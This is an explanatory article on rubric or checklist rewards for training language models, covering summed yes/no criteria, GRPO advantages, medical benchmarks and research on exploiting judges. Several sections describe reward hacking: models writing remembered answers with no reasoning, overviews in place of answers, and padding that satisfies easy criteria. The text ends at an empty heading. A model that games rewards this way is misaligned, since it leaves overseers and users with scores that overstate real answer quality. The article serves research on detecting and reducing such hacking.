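# Checklist rewards: adding up yes/no criteria to train language models

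## How a list of yes/no criteria becomes one reward

A checklist reward scores a language model's answers during training. Each prompt comes with a list of requirements that a good answer should meet. A second language model gives a yes or no for each requirement, and a formula adds these up into a single number. Training then adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most papers call the list a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports suggesting that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all use such criteria in training or in preparing data, though the reports only partly document this.

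In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts, the model being trained is called the policy. The judge, which some papers call the "verifier", is the model that checks the policy's responses. A criterion is one yes/no requirement, such as "tells the user to call emergency services", and the judge's verdict on it is 1 for yes or 0 for no. A checklist is all the criteria for one prompt, each with a weight that sets how much it counts.

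Each verdict is only a yes or a no, but their weighted total is a graded score. Training can raise that score while the quality of the answers stalls or falls, which researchers call reward hacking. They disagree on whether yes/no verdicts leave the policy less room to hack the reward, or whether adding them up teaches the policy to satisfy whichever criteria are easiest.

### Answers without a key

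Reinforcement learning has improved language models most in mathematics and programming, where software can compare a final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that this dependence on automatic checks keeps the method out of most other work. For example, a parent's question about a feverish baby has many good answers, with no answer key to check them against. The usual substitute was a reward model, a network that learns from human choices between pairs of answers. According to Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Rubrics as Rewards*, such models need many comparisons and tend to rely on surface features like length and formatting. They instead broke "is this a good answer?" into smaller questions that a judge can settle one at a time.

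Physicians wrote the yes/no criteria for HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote 48,562 different criteria. The benchmark has 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic, and each ends in a user message that the model under test must answer. One subset, HealthBench Consensus, covers 3,671 conversations and uses 34 standard criteria, validated by several physicians, for critical behaviour such as referring emergencies to hospital. Another, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 conversations on which leading models did badly when the benchmark came out.

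Paying physicians to write checklists is expensive, so training mostly relies on checklists generated by models. Gunjal and colleagues gave a language model a reference answer for each prompt and had it write 7 to 20 criteria. The largest collection in common use is *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has about 110,000 prompts with checklists. To build it, several models first draft criteria from a sample response. A merging step then combines the drafts and removes duplicates. Finally, a model compares two strong responses and adds harder criteria that separate excellent responses from exceptional ones. Medicine and science each supply 27.1% of the prompts, and instruction following, writing and chat make up the rest. Prompts in medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria. The checklists are hard enough that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averages only about 0.6 out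 of 1.

Experiments often train on RubricHub and test on HealthBench. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does this for medical policies and also tests them on the physicians' consensus criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) takes its training checklists from RubricHub and uses HealthBench as an outside check.

### The summed reward

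With K criteria, weights w and verdicts v, the reward for one response is

$$R = \frac{w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_K v_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met, and it runs from 0 to 1. Gunjal and colleagues call this method explicit aggregation. They label each criterion Essential (weight 1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) or Pitfall (0.9). Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that adding up scores linearly is still the default.

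*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its training data with a question about what to do for chest pain. A checklist for this question might have four criteria: the answer says to call emergency services (weight 5), lists warning signs such as pain spreading to the arm (3), tells the person to rest (1) and uses plain language (1). The weights add up to 10, so an answer that meets only the emergency and plain-language criteria scores (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6.

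Four verdicts can form 16 patterns but only 11 totals: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Five of the totals can each be reached by two patterns. At 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the two patterns differ only in which of the weight-1 criteria the answer meets, which matters little. The difference at 0.5 matters much more. An answer scores 0.5 if it says to call emergency services but meets no other criterion, or if it meets every other criterion but never mentions emergency services. Critics of the sum start from cases like this one, where the total doesn't show that the answer missed something essential.

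Collisions are common on real checklists too. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of responses that met the same number of criteria for the same prompt. A scoring rule that accounts for each criterion's difficulty gave the two responses different scores in 83.3% of these pairs on medical prompts and 39.3% on science prompts. The rule always gives the same score to responses that meet the same criteria, so at least that share of the pairs had met different criteria.

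When K criteria have equal weights, the reward depends only on how many are met, so it has K + 1 levels. Twenty criteria give 21 levels, in steps of 0.05. Their yes/no answers can form 1,048,576 patterns, and the 184,756 patterns with exactly ten yeses all get the same reward. Unequal weights can give more of the patterns different totals. For instance, four criteria weighted 1, 2, 4 and 8 give each of their 16 patterns its own total.

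Reducing each judgment to yes or no loses information. Before a judge model prints "yes" or "no", it assigns a probability to each, and the gap between the two on a logarithmic scale measures its confidence. Fan and colleagues used a small judge, Mistral-7B, to score groups of answers, then checked how often the average score ranked a whole group correctly by the number of criteria each answer truly met. On one dataset, confidence scores ranked 75.3% of groups correctly, compared with 31.4% for yes/no counts; on another, the figures were 14.9% and 2.3%. If every verdict were correct, the counts would rank every group correctly, so their ranking errors come from wrong verdicts, which create ties or reversals that confidence scores can sometimes correct. These results come from ranking finished answers with a single weak judge.

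### Penalties

Checklists also name faults, such as recommending a dangerous dose. One way to handle these is to give them negative points, as HealthBench does. Its criteria range from −10 to +10, and the score is the sum of the points for every criterion that applies, divided by the highest possible total. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical assistant and gives the example of a haemophilia patient whose bleeding will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. A response earns 10 points for calling for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific clotting-factor dose, and it loses 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency care. The assistant mentioned fluids but did not call for help early, give a dose or direct the user to emergency care. It therefore scored 7 − 10 = −3 points out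 of a possible 25, or −0.12, which the scoring code clips to 0.

The other convention rewards a response for avoiding faults. Mahmoud and colleagues add the absolute value of a fault's weight to the score when the response avoids that fault, then divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Gunjal and colleagues get the same effect by wording faults positively ("the response avoids misinformation"). Under this rule, the haemophilia answer scores 7 out of 35, or 0.2.

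Without clipping, the two conventions would rank responses identically, because each score is the other one shifted and rescaled. With clipping, negative weights can give the same score to low-scoring responses that credit for avoidance would separate. A haemophilia answer that met none of the positive criteria would score −10/25, which clipping raises to 0, the same score as the answer that mentioned fluids. Credit for avoidance would give the two answers 0 and 0.2. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses negative weights and clips every response's score to the range from 0 to 1 during training. In the RubricHub data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, every weight was positive, so the choice made no difference there.

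Accounts of HealthBench differ on where clipping happens. Ravichandran and colleagues clip each response's score, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes an official protocol under which a single conversation can score below zero. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that a newer version, HealthBench Professional, adjusts for response length and clips only the final average. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

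A criterion's wording also has to match the sign of its weight, which is easy to get wrong. Ahmadi and colleagues' illustrative chest-pain checklist gives "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions" a weight of −2. Each satisfied criterion adds its weight to the score, so under a literal reading an answer loses two points for avoiding unsafe instructions.

### Other ways to get one number

The simplest reward is a single pass/fail check, as in mathematics, which Gunjal and colleagues treat as a checklist with one criterion. This reward can take only two values, and it suits only tasks where one check is enough to judge the response.

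At the other extreme, the judge sees the prompt and the response and gives a single mark from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. The reasons for the mark are not recorded in the number. Gunjal and colleagues use this as their baseline, along with a version in which the judge also sees a reference answer.

In whole-list scoring, the judge still gives each response a single score, but its prompt includes the checklist and the importance labels. Papers call this implicit aggregation because the judge, rather than a formula, weighs the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with it. The judge could give 7 to the answer that only says to call emergency services and 2 to the answer that does everything else, or the reverse. Shan and Shao point out that this method needs one judge call per response instead of K and may let the judge consider how the criteria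 affect one another, but nobody can trace the score back to individual criteria.

Like the sum, an all-or-nothing reward uses a separate verdict on each criterion, but it equals 1 only if every verdict is yes, and 0 otherwise. In the chest-pain example, 15 of the 16 patterns get 0. Some benchmarks grade this way. According to *InclusionMed*, PhysicianBench counts a run as a success only if it passes every checkpoint in the case.

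### From a reward to a change in the model

Training must turn a reward, such as 0.6, into a change to the policy. Most checklist training does this with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a group-comparison method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems.

1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64; Gunjal and colleagues use 16, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses 8.
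2. The judge's verdicts give each response a reward.
3. The training code subtracts the group's average reward from each one.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The outcome is the response's advantage.
5. An update to the policy makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

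Four responses to the chest-pain question, with an average reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.21, would come out like this:

| Criteria met (by weight) | Summed reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 3 | 0.8 | +1.41 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.2 | −1.41 | 0 |

The two responses that score 0.5 receive the same advantage, although one of them leaves out the call to emergency services. Every word within a response also receives the same advantage, so the update contains no information about which criterion earned the points.

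Only differences within the group count, so shifting or scaling all the rewards equally has no effect. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that step 4 cancels the sum of weights in the denominator, because that sum is constant within a group. Step 4 also cancels the fixed gap between rewards that use unclipped negative weights and rewards that give credit for avoidance.

Step 4 also enlarges small differences. In a group with rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, where the last response met one extra criterion of weight 1, that response gets an advantage of +1.73. The successful response in a pass/fail group with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 gets the same advantage. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in systems that recommend films and books. They proved that with eight responses and 0/1 rewards, the scaling stays within a factor of 1.51 of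 a constant. With fractional rewards, it can magnify one person's vote by a factor as large as the number of voters, though they regard this bound as a worst case. One of their training runs with fractional rewards diverged, while another, with a control on length, was stable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that leaving out step 4 shrinks the signal from hard questions that the policy rarely answers correctly.

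When all rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the division is undefined. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, and the policy gets no reward signal from that prompt. The last column of the table shows such a group. With an all-or-nothing reward, long checklists make this the normal case. A policy that meets each of 20 criteria 80% of the time, independently, meets all of them in about one response out of 87, so about 91% of its groups of eight would contain no success. With the summed reward, the eight responses in those groups would almost never all get the same score. Ahmadi and colleagues keep partial credit so that the reward doesn't become too sparse to learn from.

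## The view that many coarse checks are harder to exploit than one fine score

Checklist rewards appeal to developers partly because they might be harder to hack than the reward models they replace. Gunjal and colleagues stated this most directly, writing in 2025 that "discrete, interpretable criteria are harder for models to exploit than opaque learned scores". Their reason is that a developer can see which criteria on a checklist earned the points, whereas a reward model returns only a number, which a policy can raise through length or tone without anyone seeing why. They offered this as a possibility for future work, and listed the lack of a controlled analysis of reward hacking among the paper's limitations. In a post about the work, their company, Scale AI, called the method "particularly useful against reward hacking" without qualification.

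Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, similarly describe reward hacking as a lack of precision, in which a reward model gives high marks for features, such as agreement with the user, that don't make an answer better. Asking about one named quality at a time should leave less room for this. They also prefer yes/no answers to a five-point scale, because people who agree that an answer is concise may still disagree about how concise it is. When they turned written human feedback into training data, they threw out the 13.8% of judgments marked "partially".

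The policy writes several versions of an answer, and training finds a judge's weak points by reinforcing whatever the higher-scoring versions have in common. On a fine scale, nearly every change of wording moves the score a little, so training always has some irrelevant feature to reinforce. A yes/no criterion should give the same verdict to most rewordings, and the reward changes only when a change to the answer affects whether it meets the criterion.

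*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) gives an example of an oversensitive score. The prompt asks for a sentence containing the word "dense", and both responses shown are acceptable. Skywork, a highly ranked reward model, scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. Training on Skywork's scores would teach the policy to strongly prefer the first response, though nothing in the request supports that preference.

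Narrow questions should also be easier to judge correctly. Viswanathan and colleagues ask for criteria that are objective and cover one thing each. They are especially concerned about false passes, where the judge marks an unmet criterion as met, because these often do more damage in reinforcement learning than false fails.

### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues built checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They had four models of different sizes answer each instruction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways such answers could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The simplest alternative is to have a model extract a checklist from the instruction alone, but that checklist may just repeat the instruction in pieces. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints,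 a model trained on their checklists met every constraint 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for one trained on extracted checklists.

The items are worded as yes/no questions, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores them on a much finer scale, from 0 to 100. The code averages 25 such scores for each item. Where a short program can check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, the code counts the program's result as 0 or 100 and averages it with the judge's score. The answer's reward is the weighted average of its item scores.

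The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. They used the checklist total only to choose the preferred answer in each pair. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than group comparison. DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

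The table compares policies trained on different scores. FollowBench figures are the share of prompts on which the policy met every constraint. InFoBench figures are the share of requirements it met, and Arena-Hard figures are its win rate against GPT-4 on general requests. All are percentages.

| Score used to choose the preferred answer | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
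| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 |

Only the checklist improved on the starting model in all three columns. However, Skywork did slightly better than the checklist on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, another test of general requests, where its policy won 44.8% of comparisons and the checklist policy won 36.2%.

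The most informative comparison is with the same judge working without a checklist. It also gave 25 scores from 0 to 100, in response to a nearly identical prompt, but the policy trained on those scores did worse on all three tests. The checking programs account for some of the difference on FollowBench, but even without them the checklist policy scored 73.8%, compared with 70.3% for the policy trained without a checklist. Breaking the question into items therefore helped, but coarse scoring can't explain the gain, because the judge used the same fine scale in both cases.

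Two further experiments bear on how fine the item scores need to be. Scoring by programs alone, the only variant with real yes/no verdicts, reached 73.6% on FollowBench. This beat both reward models, but the reason may be that programs are far more reliable than a language model at checks such as counting commas. The researchers also cut the number of judge scores per item from 25 to 10, 5 or 3. Results on InFoBench barely changed, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent, especially for constraints on content and situation. Steadier and finer scores therefore helped on difficult items.

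A general inability to recognise good answers does not explain the reward models' weaker results. On RewardBench, which tests whether a score ranks the better of two finished answers higher, Skywork ranked 89.9% of the difficult chat pairs correctly and the checklist 80.7%. Viswanathan and colleagues note that other researchers have also found that accuracy on such tests poorly predicts how well a score works in training.

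The policy had little opportunity to exploit the judge in this experiment, because the judge scored only answers that the starting model wrote before training began. Even so, some early versions of the policy wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, which the researchers took as a sign of reward hacking. To correct this, they added an item to every checklist, at the maximum weight of 100, that requires the answer to address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material and match the tone of the instruction.

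Wang and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the yes/no format from the effect of the questions' content. They trained several reward models on the same or similar data and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which measure how well a model picks the better answer. A standard reward model, trained on comparisons between answers, scored 78.5% and 68.9%. A model trained to answer one fixed yes/no question, whether the response was helpful, scored 79.9% and 71.4%. A model trained on yes/no questions about many specific qualities scored 83.6% and 76.3%. Most of the improvement came from asking specific questions, and a smaller part came from asking for a yes or no. These tests use finished answers, so they don't measure how easily a policy trained against each model could exploit it.

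They also trained a policy, Qwen3-32B, with group comparison. Its score on Arena-Hard v2, a harder version of the earlier test, rose from 44.0% to 55.6% with the specific yes/no questions and to 47.5% with the standard reward model. But the judge answering the yes/no questions reasoned step by step first, which the standard reward model could not do, so the format of the question may account for only part of the difference.

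### The sum, the whole-list score and the plain rating

Gunjal and colleagues tested the summed reward more directly by using real yes/no verdicts and group comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The medical test used 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and the science test used GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

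| Training reward | HealthBench score | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.082 | 30.3% |
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 0.249 | 34.1% |
| Plain rating with a reference answer | 0.316 | 37.8% |
| Summed reward, checklists by o3-mini | 0.256 | 33.3% |
| Summed reward, checklists by GPT-4o | 0.298 | 30.3% |
| Whole-list scoring, checklists by o3-mini | 0.311 | 38.6% |
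| Whole-list scoring, checklists by GPT-4o | 0.319 | 36.6% |

On the medical test, the summed reward beat the plain rating by 3% or 20%, depending on which model wrote the checklists. Whole-list scoring beat the plain rating by 25% or 28%. On the science test, the summed reward did no better than the plain rating, and with GPT-4o's checklists the trained policy was no more accurate than the untrained one. The ranking on the science test is uncertain because the standard deviations were one to five percentage points over four runs.

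These results fit poorly with the argument from transparency. The most successful checklist reward used a single score for the whole list. That score cannot be traced back to individual criteria, and there is no fixed limit on how much each criterion can contribute to it. Gunjal and colleagues concluded that a judge can balance the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights can. That may be right, but the claim about exploitation depends on separate verdicts, which this reward lacks.

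HealthBench also scores answers by adding up criteria, so a model that learned to satisfy checklists without giving better answers could still score well on it. GPQA-Diamond checks only whether the chosen option is right, and the summed reward showed no advantage there.

Specific criteria mattered more than adding up verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues tried a summed reward with the same four general criteria for every prompt: whether the response was correct, complete, concise and helpful. It scored 0.247 on the medical test, about the same as the plain rating. In another set of experiments, they trained on part of HealthBench with whole-list scoring. General criteria scored 0.290, checklists with only the essential items for each prompt scored 0.356, and full checklists scored 0.372. Checklists written by a model with access to reference answers scored 0.359, about the same as the physicians'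 own at 0.348, while checklists written without those answers scored 0.320.

Checklists helped most when the judge was weak. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, scores on the medical test rose from 22.0% with a plain rating to 26.7% with whole-list scoring. With a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the difference was only 0.1 points. The gain with the smallest judge supports the idea that specific questions make judging easier, although here too the judge gave one overall number.

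None of this measures exploitation directly. Mahmoud and colleagues, including Gunjal, later measured it and found that a stronger judge makes fewer errors on individual criteria but does not prevent reward hacking when the checklist omits important faults.

### A coarse reward that the policy exploited

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how a model can reason badly about a mathematics problem and still pass the usual yes/no check on its final answer. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Base, sometimes made a few failed attempts and then wrote the correct result with no derivation, which they call a miracle step. In other solutions it tested a formula on a few cases and declared it true for all cases, or made an error that happened not to affect the answer.

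Many of the miracle steps probably come from remembered answers. When the researchers made the policy answer without showing any reasoning, its top 64 candidates included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed solution. A reward for the final answer is the same whether the model remembered the answer or derived it, so training reinforces both.

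Mang and colleagues replaced this reward with a graded one. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro write a checklist for each problem, with items that targeted the faults they had found, for example by requiring an explicit logical link between steps. They then trained a small model to read the checklist and the solution, write an analysis and give a score from 0 to 10. Everything else about the policy's training stayed the same.

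Each policy made 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME, an American math competition. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt had a correct answer and sound reasoning. The share of solved problems rose from 26.7% with the final-answer reward to 62.6% with the checklist reward. Across all the tests, solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and solutions that skipped necessary conditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attributed to longer derivations having more opportunities for small mistakes.

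Here the policy exploited the coarse reward, and a finer reward reduced the problem. Pass/fail scoring did not prevent the exploitation because the policy could pass the check without reasoning well. The checklist helped because it made the reward depend on the reasoning as well.

A comparison of detectors also suggests this. The researchers measured how well different methods identified flawed solutions with correct answers, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The checklist scorer reached 0.693, and a model that gave a plain yes or no after reading a general description of the faults reached about 0.55. The checklist scorer had both a finer scale and problem-specific criteria, so we can't tell from this comparison which helped. Of the solutions the checklist scorer gave full marks, 17.6% were still flawed.

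In this study, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the checklists, supplied the scores the small model learned from, and judged which final solutions were sound. People who checked its judgments found them reliable (F1 about 0.90) and not biased towards the checklist-trained policy. But Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the benefit of checklists from the benefit of learning from a strong model.

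### What a single false pass can earn

The experiments mostly favour specific questions, with little to say about coarse answers. There is still a mathematical case for coarseness. In a summed reward with 0/1 verdicts, a false pass on criterion k raises the reward by exactly that criterion's share of the total weight:

$$\Delta R = \frac{w_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

If a reward averages twenty equally weighted yes/no criteria, wrongly passing one of them adds only 0.05 to a score out of 1. A single overall rating has no such limit, since one impressive but irrelevant feature could move a judge from 3 to 9 out of 10. Simple checks still sometimes pass bad responses. In one of Viswanathan and colleagues' examples, a program checking for a Spanish translation gave full marks to garbled text in several languages.

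A yes/no check also gives no extra reward for doing more than the criterion requires. In the chest-pain checklist, the item on warning signs is worth 3 of the 10 points. If three signs are enough for a yes, an answer that lists thirty earns the same 3 points, so this item doesn't reward the policy for making the list longer. A score from 0 to 100 might keep rising as the list grows.

This second property disappears if the training code uses the judge's confidence instead of its verdict. Wang and colleagues' reward is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". If those are the only two options, raising the probability of "yes" from 90% to 99% adds 2.4 to the reward, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds another 2.3. A yes/no verdict would give a reward of 1 in all three cases. A policy trained on their reward can therefore keep gaining by making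 the judge more certain, even though the questions are binary.

Each false pass adds only one item's share of the reward, but the shares add up to the whole reward. Suppose an answer truly meets 8 of 20 equal criteria and deserves 0.4. Six false passes raise its score to 0.7, and twelve raise it to 1. The checklist therefore offers good protection if each false pass requires a different trick, but much less if one habit, such as asserting every claim with confidence, works on many criteria at once. Although each verdict is all or nothing, training can still raise the average reward gradually by making a yes more likely.

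Group comparison weakens the limit further, because it measures each reward against the spread of its group. Take eight responses, seven of which score 12/20 while one scores 13/20 thanks to a false pass. Call the difference between them δ. The group's average lies δ/8 above the lower score, so the top response stands 7δ/8 above the average. The standard deviation is √7 δ/8. Dividing one by the other gives the advantage:

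$$\frac{7\delta/8}{\sqrt{7}\,\delta/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

The difference δ cancels out, so the response would get the same advantage even if the extra item were worth a thousandth of the reward. In a group of n responses, that advantage is √(n − 1), or about 3.87 for the groups of 16 that Gunjal and colleagues used.

This case is extreme because nothing else separates the responses. If the eight scores out of 20 were instead 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14 and 15, and a false pass raised one of the 12s to 13, that response's advantage would rise from 0 to only 0.46, because the other differences keep the spread wide. An item's small share of the score therefore limits the effect of a false pass when responses vary in other ways, but this limit weakens as they become more alike. Not dividing by the standard deviation would restore the limit. The top response in the first group would then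 have an advantage of about 0.044, and an item worth a tenth as much would give it a tenth of that advantage.

Training on pairs with DPO has a similar weakness. If two answers otherwise score the same, a false pass on a minor item decides which one the policy learns to prefer, regardless of the size of the difference. The filter that Viswanathan and colleagues applied could make such errors more common in the training data, because it keeps the pairs that differ most on any single item, and a badly wrong score on one item creates a large difference. Averaging 25 judge scores makes random errors less likely, but it can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

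## The view that adding up the checks pays for the easiest ones

A summed reward could mislead training even if the judge never made a mistake. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a September 2026 paper, attributes this to the addition itself, because points from any criterion can make up for points lost on any other. A policy can therefore miss the one decision that matters and recover the points with advice nobody asked for. The easiest criteria are the obvious source of those points.

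One of the paper's training prompts comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its checklist has 32 criteria, with weights that add up to 233. Repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident has a weight of 8, and listing concrete warning signs that call for urgent care has a weight of 10.

Other researchers had already described the problem. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt that asked for first-person role play. A reward with fixed weights ranked a fluent, detailed answer highly even though the answer ignored that instruction. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also warns that credit for extras can offset a failure on something essential.

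*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives checklist writers a way to test for this concern before training. They pick an essential requirement and calculate how much of the score an answer would keep if it failed that requirement but met all the others. The chest-pain answer that never mentions emergency services keeps 50%. Gunjal and colleagues told their checklist-writing model that an answer without an Essential item is "invalid". Yet with the weights they use in training, if a checklist had one Essential, three Important and four Optional items, an answer that missed only the Essential item would still get 77% of the reward.

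### What "cheap" means in a sum

If $p_k$ is the pass rate of criterion k, the probability that the policy's response meets it, and W is the total weight, the policy's average reward on a prompt is

$$E[R] = \frac{w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_K p_K}{W}$$

Raising any criterion's pass rate by ten percentage points adds a tenth of its share of the weight to the average reward, however hard the improvement was. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care with reminding the patient to drink fluids. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy doesn't reliably have, while the reminder takes almost no skill, yet both earn the same reward if their weights are equal. The paper presents this as an argument about what the reward favours and doesn't claim to prove what training will produce.

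On its own, the argument can't explain why a policy would stop at the easy criteria. The sum is highest when the policy meets all of them, and meeting the easy ones doesn't make the hard ones less valuable. Any preference has to come from the way training moves the policy. Group comparison learns only from differences between responses, and *CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training general-purpose agents, makes this visible by splitting the advantage of response i into one term per criterion. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the split is

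$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(v_{ik} - \hat{p}_k)}{W\sigma}$$

where $v_{ik}$ is the verdict on criterion k, $\hat{p}_k$ is the share of the group that meets it and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the responses meet a criterion, or none does, its term is zero for every response, whatever its weight.

A simple model shows what happens between those extremes. Suppose that the verdicts are independent and that training adjusts each criterion separately through its log-odds, $\theta_k = \ln\big(p_k/(1-p_k)\big)$. A small change in $\theta_k$ changes the pass rate by $p_k(1-p_k)$ times as much, so the learning pressure on the criterion is

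$$\frac{\partial E[R]}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{w_k\,p_k(1-p_k)}{W}$$

At equal weight, a criterion the policy meets 40% of the time gets about five times the pressure of one it meets 5% of the time (0.24 against 0.0475). A criterion at 0% gets none. The same change in log-odds also moves a 40% pass rate further than a 5% one, so the 40% rate would initially rise about 25 times as fast. The 5% criterion would need about five times the weight to get equal pressure, but Gunjal and colleagues' Essential items have only 3.3 times the weight of their Optional ones.

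Pressure also falls to zero for a criterion that the policy always meets, such as advice it gives in every response. In this model, training therefore favours criteria that the policy already meets about half the time, rather than the easiest ones. An essential point that the policy rarely makes contributes little to learning. For example, if the policy meets a criterion 5% of the time, all the responses in a group of eight will miss it about 66% of the time.

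All the responses in a group often get the same result on a criterion. *RuACT* (2026) reports on 122,768 cases of one criterion applied to one group of eight responses, from training Qwen3-4B on medical questions. No response met the criterion in 25% of the cases, and every response met it in 36%, so in about 61% of the cases the criterion gave no basis for preferring one response over another. The model could usually meet the criteria it had missed when they were stated in the prompt. For 100 criteria that no response had met, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the untrained model's pass rate from 1.13% to 91.25%. But some criteria give away the answer. For example, one from Gunjal and colleagues names the most sensitive scan for stones in the ureter. A high pass rate with such a hint doesn't prove that the model could have worked out the answer without it.

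Real criteria are not independent, and this can reverse the pressure. When verdicts are correlated, the pressure on criterion k is the covariance between its verdict and the whole reward:

$$\frac{1}{W}\left[w_k\,p_k(1-p_k) + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(v_k, v_j)\right]$$

*CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and criteria worth 3, 3, 1 and 1 points. The responses earn 6, 4, 4 and 3 points. Half the responses meet the third criterion, and in the simple model this pass rate creates the most pressure to meet a criterion. But both of those responses earned 4 points, slightly below the average of 4.25, so training makes them less likely. The third criterion's own weight contributes +0.25 to its covariance with total points, but one of the two responses that meet it is the only one in the group that misses the first criterion, which contributes −0.375.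 In the paper's medical training runs, over 25% of samples contained at least one criterion whose signal was lost in this way when responses were compared within a group.

Easy criteria can also gain influence when they are correlated. If one habit, such as adding another paragraph of general advice, meets several minor criteria at once, the reward for that habit is the sum of their weights.

### Hard criteria do improve, but slowly

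In practice, what the policy learns on one prompt carries over to others, so a criterion can rise from 0%, although in the simple model it would stay there. *RuACT* tracked 931 criteria that no response had met at the start. After 200 steps of ordinary group comparison with a summed reward, 35% of them were met by at least one response in eight. In a separate test of the untrained model, 32 new attempts met only 17% of such criteria at least once.

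Huang and colleagues sorted criteria by how well the untrained model did on them, then trained three models on general and science prompts, keeping each criterion's weight fixed. Their judge scored each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes/no verdict. Scores on hard criteria rose by 1.5 to 2.5 points, compared with 0.14 on easy ones. Easy criteria had little room to rise, and some criteria were probably classed as hard because of unlucky first scores, which would make the gain look larger. Even so, models trained on a fixed-weight sum clearly did not improve only on the easy criteria.

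It did leave a wide gap between hard and easy criteria. After training, only 29% to 42% of responses cleared the threshold for hard criteria, while 88% to 89% cleared the one for easy criteria. The answers had also grown to three to six times their original length. Yazdani and colleagues used a scoring rule that accounts for how well each criterion separates the current responses. On hard and very hard medical and science criteria, they got 2.8 to 5.6 points more than ordinary group comparison. Their average gain across four test sets was 1.7 points. This suggests that the usual method wastes some of the signal from hard criteria.

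### Medical policies that scored higher and answered worse

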